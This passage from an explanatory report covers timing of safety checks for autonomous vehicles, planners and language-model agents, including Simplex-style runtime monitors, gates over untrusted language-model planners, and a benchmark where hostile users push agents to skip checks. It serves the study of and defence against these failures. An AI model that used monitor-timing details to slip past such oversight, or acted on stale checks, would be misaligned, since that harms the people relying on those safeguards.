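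Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any collision it detects, even under public pressure to keep roads clear. Cruise had been heavily criticized for cars that got stuck and blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests this may have encouraged a design that moved off so quickly. Blocking a road can do harm, particularly if an ambulance is behind the car, but that harm builds up over minutes, and the car waited only a twentieth of a second.

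Before the collision, the same car had been too slow to act. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided touching the woman only by braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. It began to brake half a second after she landed. There was no time for a check by then, so any check had to happen in the two seconds between the other driver hitting her, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras, and her landing. The car kept its speed for the first of those seconds and then accelerated slightly.

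### Slowing down while the check runs

An agent can reduce the harm that builds up during its safety check by taking a partial action. For example, a delivery robot can slow down for a dark shape while it checks what the shape is.

In the network example, cutting the connection causes a loss of 10, and each second of an ongoing theft adds 20. Suppose the program can also halve the speed of the connection. This causes a loss of 2 because it slows down legitimate work, but an ongoing theft then adds only 10 per second. The probability of theft is 0.3, and a perfect check takes 1.5 seconds.

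If the program leaves the connection at full speed during the check, the expected loss is 0.3 × (10 + 20 × 1.5), or 12. Cutting the connection at once has a loss of 10, so the check isn't worth the delay without a partial action. If the program slows the connection first, the expected loss is 2 + 0.3 × (10 + 10 × 1.5), or 9.5, which makes the check worthwhile.

| Length of check | Check at full speed | Slow down, then check | Cut at once |
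|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | **6** | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 s | 9 | **8** | 10 |
| 1.5 s | 12 | **9.5** | 10 |
| 2 s | 15 | 11 | **10** |

Slowing down is the best choice for checks that last between 0.67 and 1.67 seconds. A shorter check ends before the slowdown has prevented enough theft to be worthwhile, and a longer one lets a thief take too much even at half speed. The benefit also depends on how likely theft is. At a theft probability of 0.1, slowing down extends the longest worthwhile check from 4.5 seconds to 7. At 0.6, slowing down doesn't help with a check of any length, and the program should cut the connection unless it can finish the check within a third of a second.

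A full intervention is better still if the program can reverse it with little loss, like the removable dam in the valley. Suppose the program can suspend the connection during the check and, if the transfer is a backup, restore it with a total loss of 3. The expected loss then falls to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3, or 5.1.

Gentle braking would have made a large difference in Tempe. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was coming out of a bend, 74 metres from the point of collision, and the woman had just entered the lane next to it. Suppose the car had started braking then at a comfortable 2 m/s², simply because its software could not reliably identify what was ahead. By the time it recognised the emergency, it would have been doing about 33 mph with 27 metres left, and it could have stopped within Uber's own braking limits. Even if it had kept braking gently through a one-second pause before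 braking harder, it would have reached the woman's path at about 11 mph, more than a second later than the real car did, and she might have been clear of it by then.

If the object had turned out harmless, the car could have returned to its old speed at the same gentle rate and lost about 0.7 seconds of travel time. A car that did this for every doubtful object would be slow and annoying to follow, so a designer would still need a threshold for gentle braking. That threshold can be far lower than the one for an emergency stop because a false alarm does much less harm.

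In San Francisco, gentle braking would have helped in the two seconds before the woman landed in front of the car. If the Cruise car had started braking at 2 m/s² when the other driver hit her, it would have been travelling at about 8 mph when she landed, instead of 18, and would have been about 11 metres from the point of contact, instead of 6.5. It would then have had ample room to stop, even without predicting where she would fall.

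Partial actions can also be dangerous. A car that slows down on a fast road may be hit from behind, and a thief who notices the connection has slowed may copy the most valuable files first. Some actions have no safe partial version. Once the woman was under the Cruise car, pulling over at walking pace would still have dragged her along the road.

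## How should limited time be divided between finding a good action and proving it safe?

A real-time agent needs computing time both to find a useful action and to establish that it is harmless. A robot may drive somewhere it can't leave if it spends all its time looking for the quickest route, but it may never reach its destination if it spends all its time proving that it can stop.

### Planning with a fixed number of steps

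In real-time search, a planner must choose each move after a fixed amount of computation, even if it has not found a complete route. The limit is usually a number of states expanded, where expanding a state means working out which moves are possible from it and where they lead.

LSS-LRTA\*, a widely used planner, expands the states with the lowest f = g + h first, where g is the cost of getting to a state and h is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. When it reaches its expansion limit, it commits to the path towards the most promising state on the frontier, the edge of the area it has explored. This can take the agent into a dead end, a state from which it can't reach any goal.

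In the map below, the floor slopes down to the right so steeply that a robot can't move left. It can move right, up or down on the map, and it can stand still only at the start S, on a ledge P or at the goal G. Black squares are walls.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | S | · | · | · | · | · | · | ■ | G |
| **B** | ■ | ■ | P | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | · |
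| **C** | ■ | ■ | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |

Suppose the planner has six expansions and h is the number of moves to the goal, ignoring walls. Every open square in row A has an f of 8, while the ledge has an f of 10 because it is off the direct line. LSS-LRTA\* expands S, A2, A3, A4, A5 and A6, then sends the robot to A7, where it is stuck.

### SafeRTS

*Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) introduced SafeRTS, a planner that divides its expansions between looking for the goal and looking for a safe state. The user supplies a test that marks some states as safe and an estimate of how many moves any state is from the nearest safe one. On the map, the safe states are S, P and G. In a driving simulation, they might be the states in which the car is stationary.

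SafeRTS starts with ten expansions towards the goal, as LSS-LRTA\* would. It then uses up to ten expansions to look for a route from the most promising frontier state to a safe state. If it finds one, every state on that route has a proven way to safety, and so does every explored state that leads to the route. If it fails, it doubles the number of expansions in each stage and returns to exploring. It alternates between the two stages until time runs out.

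The planner then looks for the most promising frontier state whose path passes through a state with a proven way to safety, and commits the agent to that path as far as the last such state. If there isn't one, the agent stays where it is, keeps the search results and continues planning. If it can't stay where it is, SafeRTS reports that it has no safe path.

Cserna and colleagues proved that SafeRTS keeps the agent safe and eventually gets it to the goal if several conditions hold. The number of states must be finite, the start and the goal must be safe, and the goal must be reachable from every safe state. The agent must be able to stay put in any safe state. Every move must cost at least some fixed amount, and h, the estimate of the remaining cost, must be consistent, meaning that it never overestimates that cost and no move lowers it by more than the move's own cost. The planner must have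 exact information about the current state and be able to predict the result of every move.

The proof covers a strict version of SafeRTS, which commits only to reaching a state that the user's test marks as safe. In the experiments, Cserna and colleagues used the looser rule described above because it seemed to perform slightly better.

The tests of SafeRTS used a racetrack, where a car that goes too fast can't avoid the walls, and a grid full of moving obstacles with a few protected bunkers. LSS-LRTA\* still crashed in some runs when it had 1,000 expansions, but SafeRTS never failed. A simpler planner that used only the safe states it happened to come across did better than LSS-LRTA\* but was not reliable. Keeping the agent safe therefore required deliberately searching for safe states as well as for the goal.

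### Exploring first and proving afterwards

A year later, *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Gall and Ruml, 2019) proposed finishing all the exploration before attempting any proofs. Its Real-time Framework for Safety devotes a fixed share of expansions, called the exploration ratio, to exploring. The table compares the two methods on the map, with stages of two expansions instead of ten for SafeRTS and a ratio of one half for the new framework.

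| Expansion | SafeRTS | Real-time Framework for Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explore S | Explore S |
| 2 | Explore A2 | Explore A2 |
| 3 | Prove A3, find ledge P | Explore A3, find ledge P |
| 4 | Explore A3 again | Try to prove A4 |
| 5 | Explore A4 | Continue through A5 |
| 6 | Try to prove A5 | Continue through A6 |

Both methods send the robot to A3, which is one move from the ledge. On the next turn, neither can find a way to safety further along row A, so the robot moves down to the ledge and can continue along row C to the goal. SafeRTS expanded A3 twice, while the newer framework used the extra expansion to look one square further.

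Safety proofs become easier, or at least no harder, after more exploration. Cserna, Gall and Ruml proved that further exploration never increases the number of expansions needed to find the shortest routes to safety for a given set of states. The planner already has any route that lies entirely within the explored area, and if a route leaves that area, it only has to search the part beyond the frontier.

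The theorem is about the effort of proving safety and doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach its goal sooner. The newer framework also has to know its time limit in advance. If something interrupts it while it is still exploring, it may not have attempted any proofs. SafeRTS works more like an anytime algorithm and may already have attempted several by then.

The researchers compared the two in a simulation they built called Airspace, in which an aircraft travels further per move at higher altitudes but meets obstacles everywhere above altitude 1. The user's test marks altitudes 0 and 1 as safe. The first three columns of figures below are their measurements, and the last is the average number of expansions per successful proof, including expansions spent on failed attempts.

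| Altitude | States with a way to safety | Expansions if the proof succeeds | Expansions if it fails | Expansions per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 70% | 18 | 3 | 19 |
| 15 | 35% | 45 | 13 | 69 |
| 19 | 6% | 68 | 7 | 178 |

Flying at altitude 15 is five times as fast as flying at altitude 3, but each successful proof takes about 17 times as many expansions. A planner with more computing time can therefore fly faster without giving up its route to safety.

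The newer framework flew faster than SafeRTS when it used half its expansions to explore. In a version with fewer obstacles, reducing exploration to 10% increased its speed further, and combining this with a method that searches deeper doubled its speed. The researchers did not recommend these settings in general, because the right ratio depends on how hard the proofs are.

On the racetrack, SafeRTS often reached the goal sooner, although the newer framework drove faster and could always head for the most promising frontier state. The researchers concluded that the racetrack was a poor test of safe planners. The result also shows that proving the most promising move safe helps little if h is a poor guide to which moves lead to the goal. In the grid with moving obstacles, neither method was consistently better. Every planner in the 2019 tests avoided all dead ends, so these results compare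 only how quickly the planners reached the goal.

### Finishing the essential part first

Engineers of real-time computer systems use anytime algorithms in a design called imprecise computation. *Scheduling Real-Time, Periodic Jobs Using Imprecise Results*, by Liu, Lin and Natarajan, gives the example of Newton's method, which solves an equation by improving a guess in every round.

*Checkpointing Imprecise Computation* (Bettati, Bowen and Chung, 1992) divides each task into a mandatory part, which produces an acceptable result, and an optional part, which improves it. If the deadline arrives during the optional part, the system uses the result it has and accepts some error. Failing to finish the mandatory part by the deadline is a timing fault. The scheduler first ensures that every mandatory part will finish in time, then divides the remaining time to minimize the total error.

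Suppose a delivery robot has 100 milliseconds to check its braking and plan its route. The braking check has a mandatory part of 30 milliseconds and an optional part of 20, and route planning has a mandatory part of 10 and an optional part of 80. The mandatory parts leave 60 milliseconds. If a task's error is the fraction of its optional part left undone, each extra millisecond reduces the error by 1/20 for the braking check and by 1/80 for route planning. The scheduler should therefore finish the braking check and give the remaining 40 milliseconds to route planning, for a total error of 0.5. Giving all 60 to route planning would leave a total error of 1.25.

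Bettati and colleagues also treat time reserved for fault recovery as mandatory. If no fault occurs, the scheduler can give that time to other work. A robot could likewise reserve enough time to compute a stopping manoeuvre and use the rest to improve its route.

In *Scheduling Real-time Deep Learning Services as Imprecise Computations* (2020), Yao, Hao and colleagues applied the design to neural networks that recognise images, giving each a mandatory part and several optional parts. Overall accuracy rose by 10% to 20%, with almost no missed deadlines.

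Safety checks fit this design less well, because their verdicts can get worse with time and an unfinished proof may establish nothing. Anything the agent relies on to stay safe therefore has to fit in the mandatory part.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture separates safety from performance by using two controllers. A complex controller that nobody has been able to verify runs the system most of the time. A monitor switches control to a simple, trusted controller before the system leaves the region from which it can recover. Runtime assurance is the broader term for designs that check and correct an untrusted controller while it operates.

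The monitor has to act before a safety rule is broken. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

They also describe a case in which the untrusted controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 fighter jet, which fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

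The system waits until late in a dive because false alarms could make it useless. One pilot told researchers that a single needless manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that the system would not be a nuisance if it acted less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

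### The latest switching time

For a braking vehicle, the last possible moment is easy to calculate. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance D. Its brakes slow it by a, and they take effect r seconds after the monitor hands over. If the handover comes after t seconds, the car covers vt before it, vr during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking. To stop in time, it needs

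vt + vr + v²/(2a) ≤ D

Dividing by v and rearranging gives the latest switching time:

t\* = D/v − r − v/(2a)

With a speed of 15 m/s (about 34 mph), an obstacle 60 metres ahead, braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, t\* is 4 − 0.2 − 1.25 = 2.55 seconds. A monitor that runs every tenth of a second has to hand over at 2.5 seconds, because its next check, at 2.6 seconds, would be too late.

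| Situation | Latest switching time |
|---|---|
| Dry road, steady 15 m/s | 2.55 s |
| Wet road, brakes half as strong | 1.3 s |
| Dry road, complex controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the handover | 1.45 s |
| Dry road, steady 30 m/s | Already too late |

A monitor that can't predict what the complex controller will do has to allow for the worst case, such as accelerating towards the obstacle. Handing over before the latest switching time may also be better, because it leaves a margin for error and allows gentler braking, though it causes more false alarms.

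*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of applying this idea to more complicated motion. One, model predictive shielding, lets the main controller continue only if the trusted one could still take over safely after the next short interval. Another, gatekeeper, searches many possible switching times for the latest safe one.

A car driving over a railway crossing reaches a point where stopping would leave it on the tracks. A monitor that checks only one interval ahead would never let the car reach that point, so the car would wait at the crossing forever. A monitor that considers later switching times can establish that the car could drive across and stop on the far side.

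Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which a robot had to go down a narrow hallway while a faster obstacle repeatedly swept through it. The only shelter was a pocket in the wall. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass, then continued to its goal, and the main controller was in control 87.5% of the time. With model predictive shielding, the main controller was in control only 55.3% of the time, and the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. The robot also failed to reach the goal with a third method, which adjusts the controller's commands instead of switching.

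Gatekeeper's advantage depends on predicting the main controller correctly. At the crossing, the monitor lets the car proceed because it predicts that the controller will drive all the way across. If the controller instead stops the car on the tracks, the planned fallback is no longer available. The monitor should let an untrusted controller proceed this way only if the controller commits to a definite plan that the monitor can check and enforce.

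### What a route to safety depends on

In all these designs, an agent may act before it has finished looking for the best action, provided it has already established a way to reach safety and the action keeps that option open. The delivery robot can drive on while it is still comparing routes, as long as it has established that it can stop. This works only if safe states exist, the agent can recognise them, and they stay safe until the agent gets there.

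Some agents have no obvious safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, though Hobbs and colleagues note that it can circle in a clear area. The patient who may need a ventilator has no safe option, because both treatment and waiting can kill. Even where a safe state exists, the agent may not find it in time. Cserna and colleagues proved that no real-time planner can be safe in every world. They imagined a fork where one branch leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, but the two look identical for farther than the planner can search before it must act. Whichever branch it chooses could be the dead end.

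A test for safe states can also be wrong. Cruise's taxi treated pulling over as safe while a woman was underneath it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a safety filter can fail together with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera feed or map. Using different algorithms or sensors makes such shared failures less likely, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends the design from controlling a vehicle to perceiving its surroundings.

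Errors in the model of the agent's own abilities are just as dangerous. Suppose the monitor in the braking example assumes a dry road when the road is wet. It hands over to the trusted controller at 2.5 seconds, when the obstacle is 22.5 metres away and it is too late to stop. The controller brakes as designed, but the car covers 3 metres before the brakes take effect and hits the obstacle at about 10.4 m/s, or 23 mph.

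Finally, a route to safety can close after the agent has checked it. Another vehicle may take the empty space at the roadside, so the agent has to keep renewing its proof. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) points out that when each proof has less than full confidence, repeated checks compound the uncertainty. If every check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving a route, an agent that checked ten times a second would make at least one such error in about 63% of ten-second periods. Most of these errors would do no harm, because the agent would not need the route at that moment, but a designer can't assume that 99% confidence at each check gives 99% confidence for the whole journey.

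### Learned controllers and language models

Simplex suits learned controllers because its safety argument doesn't depend on understanding how they work. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used it with a mobile robot controller trained by imitation, and it maintained safety when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. Their system chooses among several trusted controllers as it runs, because a single one proven to recover from only a small set of states would take over more often than necessary.

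*Learning When to Act* (2026) applies the design to a controller that learns by trial and error. The monitor switches to the backup before the system tilts so far that recovery would need more force than is available. Switching later would give the learned controller more freedom, but the backup might then be unable to recover.

The monitor must also finish its computation on time. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* combines Simplex with imprecise computation, adjusting the precision of the safety check to the time left before the deadline. On a small microprocessor, the quickest version is guaranteed to finish within about 33 milliseconds. A car moving at 15 m/s travels about half a metre in that time, so the monitor has to subtract half a metre from the distance available for stopping.

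There is less evidence for language models. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) considers systems in which a gate inspects the actions proposed by an untrusted planner, which may be a language model, and passes control to a certified fallback when it rejects one. Ideally, engineers could replace the planner without repeating the safety argument, but the paper argues that a widely used way of certifying the gate prevents this. Engineers could run into this problem if, for example, they measured the gate's error rate on one model's proposals and assumed it would hold for the next model's.

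*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a similar gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. The gate's assurance remains probabilistic because it has to evaluate what a change means, rather than check a formula as a braking monitor can.

The latest switching time still applies to such agents when their work can be undone. Suppose a language model agent is moving a company's database during a one-hour maintenance window. Restoring the old database takes ten minutes, plus half a minute for every minute the agent has spent on the move. After t minutes, the agent can restore the database in time only if t + 10 + 0.5t ≤ 60, so it has to finish the move or start restoring within about 33 minutes. If the agent also has to email customers about the move, it should complete its checks before sending those emails, however much of the hour is left, because it can't take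 them back.

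## How do language model agents cope when the world moves while they think?

Most tests of language model agents pause the world while the agent reasons and update it only after the agent acts. An agent that reasons for ten minutes faces the same world as one that reasons for a second, so these tests can't show that an agent has thought for too long.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, software that runs a set of games and advances each one at a fixed interval. If the agent has no action ready, the game applies a default action, and the agent goes on reasoning about a state that is already out of date.

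The interval is measured in tokens. A language model writes one token at a time at a nearly constant speed, so the token count can serve as a clock that doesn't depend on the hardware. When the researchers timed DeepSeek's models, each extra token took about 0.047 seconds, and the token count explained 99.9% of the variation in running time. They allowed between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens per move. At that speed even 4,000 tokens take about three minutes, so these games are far slower than driving a car.

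There are three games. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that soon disappear, without running into a wall, an obstacle or itself. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a partner that follows a script. The default action is to keep moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and to stand idle in Overcooked. Scores range from 0 to 1, and each is an average of 32 runs, with four attempts at each of eight versions of a game.

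### A fast agent, a slow agent and both together

The reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose a new move at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and thought for as long as it needed before writing a series of moves.

With 8,000 tokens per move, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. In one game of Snake, it went for the nearest apple and crashed three moves later. The planning agent could foresee such traps, but it needed time to do so. The table shows average scores over the three games at medium difficulty. The last column shows AgileThinker, which combines the two models.

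| Tokens per move | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

AgileThinker runs R1 and V3 in parallel. R1 reasons without interruption. Near the end of each interval, V3 receives the current game state, R1's reasoning so far, and a warning that this reasoning started from an earlier state and may be out of date. V3 then chooses the move. In the game of Snake above, R1 was still working on the first step when the snake reached the third, so its plan would have come too late. But its unfinished reasoning already showed that the nearest apple led to a crash and that the snake could wait, so V3 steered towards a safer apple.

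This works because some conclusions stay true longer than others. The snake's position changes at every step, but a dead end between two obstacles is still there five steps later. As the games got harder, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50, a much smaller drop than the reactive agent's.

The designer still has to divide each interval between the two models. With 8,000 tokens per move, V3 did poorly when it had only 500 of them. It did best with about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games, which was close to the most it would normally use. If V3 starts earlier than it needs to, it receives less of R1's reasoning and finishes before the interval ends.

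The advantage also shrinks when time is very short. At 4,000 tokens per move, AgileThinker scored 0.42 in Snake, while V3 alone scored 0.48. Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment on hard games with a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2. At 8,000 tokens per move, the combined agent averaged 0.55 and the reactive agent 0.42. At 4,000, the combined agent averaged only 0.39. A likely reason is that the slow model hadn't yet written much that was useful.

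### Why a simple cut-off failed

Wen and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, in which a single reasoning model thinks until its time is up and is then forced to move. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, R1's average score was 0.01, far below V3's 0.39. R1 produced useful moves mainly when it finished reasoning within the limit, and cutting it off usually left the agent with no move.

R1 was therefore acting like a contract algorithm that had been given too little time. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues had found that reasoning models were roughly interruptible on mathematics and programming problems, so a designer can't assume that a model that is interruptible on one kind of task will be interruptible on another. AgileThinker avoids this problem by having a second model turn R1's unfinished reasoning into a move, so R1 never has to stop and answer.

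Limiting a model's reasoning with a budget was not reliable either. Gemini 2.5 Flash lets users set one, but the model often exceeded it. Its score in Freeway fell from 0.93 with 32,000 tokens per move to 0.09 with 8,000 and zero with 4,000.

### Training a model against the clock

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, object to AgileThinker's fixed split between fast and slow thinking because the right amount of thought changes from one moment to the next. They trained a single model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, to adjust how much it reasons as the situation changes. It learned by trial and error on variants of Snake and of Frogger, another road-crossing game.

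They made three changes to the usual training. First, the game kept moving while the model reasoned. Second, the program inserted each new state into the model's reasoning immediately instead of waiting for its next action, so the model could reconsider crossing when a car came closer. Third, the time pressure rose gradually. Training began with 1,600 tokens between game updates, and the interval shrank by the same proportion every 40 training steps until it reached 50 tokens at step 640, which works out to a cut of about a fifth each time.

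The next table shows the share of the available reward the model earned in Snake as the researchers added one change at a time. The model had not seen the new task in training.

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | 100 | 50 | New task, 200 tokens | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
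| New states arrive during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Pressure rises gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Training in a moving world made the largest difference. Fresh observations helped a lot at 200 tokens but little at 50, perhaps because at 50 the model had hardly any reasoning left in which to use them. The gradual schedule recovered most of the remaining loss on familiar tasks. But on the new task at 50 tokens, fresh observations and the gradual schedule together added only eight points.

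When the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50, the trained model lost 18% of its reward on familiar tasks and AgileThinker lost 60%. On new tasks, AgileThinker earned 18% of the reward on average. The test was harsh for AgileThinker because it ran on the same small model, trained in games that wait for each move, instead of on V3 and R1. The strongest rival was a model trained with a forced cut-off. At 400 tokens it did about as well as the full method, so R1 may have struggled with cut-offs partly because it hadn't been trained with them.

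Schneider and colleagues also sorted the failures in a new Frogger task, in which the frog has to cross the road and come back. In some failures a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning, and in others the model made a wrong move.

| Training | Tokens between updates | Failed by waiting | Failed by a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
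| The game waits | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced cut-off | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Forced cut-off | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| All three changes | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| All three changes | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

At 50 tokens, the first model always checked for too long and the second usually acted too soon. The third made both mistakes, but much less often.

The experiment is far from a test of an agent that could hurt someone. It covers one small model and two simple, two-dimensional games, and it measures time in tokens. The gradual schedule needs a world whose speed the trainer can set, so an agent for real traffic would have to learn in a simulator. The scores also don't measure harm. A frog that dies while waiting loses the same reward as one that jumps under a car, so the model had no reason to learn which error to avoid when one is worse than the other.

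### A correct check of a world that has gone

The games penalize an agent for acting late, but an agent that acts on time can also rely on an outdated check. Suppose someone asks an agent to pay a £1,200 bill, as long as at least £500 stays in the account. The agent reads a balance of £2,000, works out that £800 would be left, and decides to pay. While it is reasoning, a direct debit takes £700. The agent then sends the £1,200 based on the old balance, which leaves £100 in the account.

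The world can change between an agent's check and the action based on it. Computer security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Programmers have long had to guard against it, for example when a program checks who owns a file and another program swaps the file before the first one opens it. The gap is usually tiny in ordinary software, but with a language model it lasts as long as the reasoning. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) timed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 as it did ten desktop tasks. An average of 6.51 seconds passed between the screenshot and the action based on it, ranging from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

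Even if delay itself does no harm, a longer check is more likely to give a verdict that is already out of date. Suppose a five-second check is right 90% of the time and a sixty-second check 99% of the time. If relevant changes come at random, once every m seconds on average, the probability that a verdict is still up to date after T seconds is e<sup>−T/m</sup>. With a change every five minutes on average, and outdated verdicts counted as wrong, the short check is right 88.5% of the time and the long one 81%. The long check is better only if changes come less often than about once every ten minutes.

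It is hard to say how often this matters in practice. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only two papers devoted to the problem. The earlier one, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), examined 66 office, travel, messaging and banking tasks and found 56 in which an agent reads something, such as a calendar, and later acts as if it had not changed. An error could occur in any of these 56 tasks, but the count doesn't show how often one does.

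The other study, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine purpose-built web pages that changed on a schedule and on five real websites. In one case, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. All ten agents bought at the new price. Three of them were not misled by layout changes, such as an advertisement moving to where they were about to click, because they selected a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. This method doesn't help when only the price beside the button changes.

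*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes the problem in a wider safety test of 570 simulated cases. In the relevant cases, a hostile user asks for several linked jobs at once, insists that all the checks are done, and urges the agent not to repeat them, while the simulated tools return outdated information. An agent passes if it refuses or if it confirms the current state before any action with serious effects. Across 13 models, the average pass rate was 31%. Llama-3.1-8B passed 2% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 69%, GPT-5.1 87% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 100%.

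The newer models in each family generally did better, but a model can also pass by distrusting the user, without noticing anything about timing. The average for all five kinds of hostile request was almost the same, at 32%, so the test may mostly measure distrust. It also doesn't show how often a model would needlessly refuse or recheck when the user is honest.

### Keeping a verdict valid until the agent acts

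Warning the agent is the easiest remedy and seems to be the weakest. Jiang and colleagues told an agent to be careful about page updates and saw no measurable improvement. Chen and colleagues added a list of dangers to the agents' instructions, with a reminder to check the state again before critical actions, and found limited gains that varied by model. A warning doesn't shorten the time between looking and acting. If an agent looks again and then reasons for another six seconds, the state can change again before it acts.

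Rechecking the page just before acting did work. Jiang and colleagues used a small program that recorded every change to the page's content and layout while the agent planned, and cancelled the action if there had been any. The agent they used failed in all 14 cases without this recheck and in none with it, over ten attempts at each. The recheck added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and cut the gap between checking the page and acting from about ten seconds to 0.13.

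A recheck can only catch changes in the things it examines. Xu built one that checks the screen and the list of open windows for changes just before each click, in less than a tenth of a second. It caught the change in all 180 trials where it showed up on the screen or in that list, but almost none of the changes that left no visible trace. A recheck that examines everything can stop the agent for irrelevant changes. Many websites refresh their advertisements constantly, and Jiang and colleagues' program may stop the agent each time. For the payment, the recheck should cover only the balance, the amount and the recipient.

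Rechecking also fails if the world changes faster than the agent can think. Suppose an agent repeats a sixty-second check whenever something relevant changed during it. If changes come every five minutes, it will need 73 seconds on average. If they come every 30 seconds, it will need more than seven minutes. Expiring login codes are an extreme case, because an agent that always takes longer than the code lasts can keep asking for new ones forever. A recheck would only stop it from submitting an expired code. The agent has to think less, or do its thinking before it asks for the code.

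An agent can waste less time if it learns of a change as soon as it happens. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a large model with a watcher model of 0.8 billion parameters, which monitors the screen and answers fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or the target of a click is still there. Based on the answers, simple rules interrupt the large model's reasoning or cancel its pending action. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, or about two more tasks. The watcher can still miss a change or interrupt needlessly, which throws away good reasoning.

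The gap shrinks further if the check and the action become one operation. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tools so that the agent no longer had to reason between reading and acting, which cut the gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. Together with two other measures, this reduced the share of runs with a risky sequence from 12% to 8%. It isn't clear how those percentages fit with the 55 of 66 plans they had judged risky by hand, so the shorter gap is the more reliable result. Their automatic detector, meant to find pairs worth merging, caught only 14% of the risky sequences in the agent's own plans.

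For the payment, the agent could send the bank an order to pay £1,200 only if at least £500 will remain. The agent can then reason for as long as it needs, because the bank tests the condition as it moves the money. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers do something similar, carrying out a click only if the facts behind it still hold. This works for conditions that a simple program can test, such as a balance. Judging whether an invoice looks genuine still requires the slow check, although a program can at least confirm that the invoice is the same file the agent examined.

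Another option is to lock the state, so that nothing relevant can change until the agent has finished. Databases do this routinely, and Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers let an agent briefly freeze part of a page. But anyone else who needs to change that state has to wait. If the agent locks the account for six seconds, the direct debit is delayed by six seconds, which is harmless. If the agent stalls while it holds the lock, the rent may not get paid. Some states can't be locked at all, such as the position of a pedestrian on a road.

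If a designer can't use a lock or a conditional order, they can give each verdict an expiry time. To keep the chance of acting on an outdated verdict below 1%, the verdict should last no longer than about a hundredth of the average time between relevant changes. For an account that changes once an hour, that is 36 seconds, which is enough for an agent that takes six or seven seconds to act. For one that changes every five minutes, it is three seconds, and most verdicts would expire before the agent could use them. The clock should start when the agent reads the balance, not when it reaches its verdict. Likewise, if a person approves a payment at five o'clock based on a balance from noon, the clock should start at noon.

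## When should a fast verdict go to slow review?

Sending a decision on to slower review takes time and often somebody's attention, so an agent needs a rule for when deferral is worthwhile.

### The deferral rule

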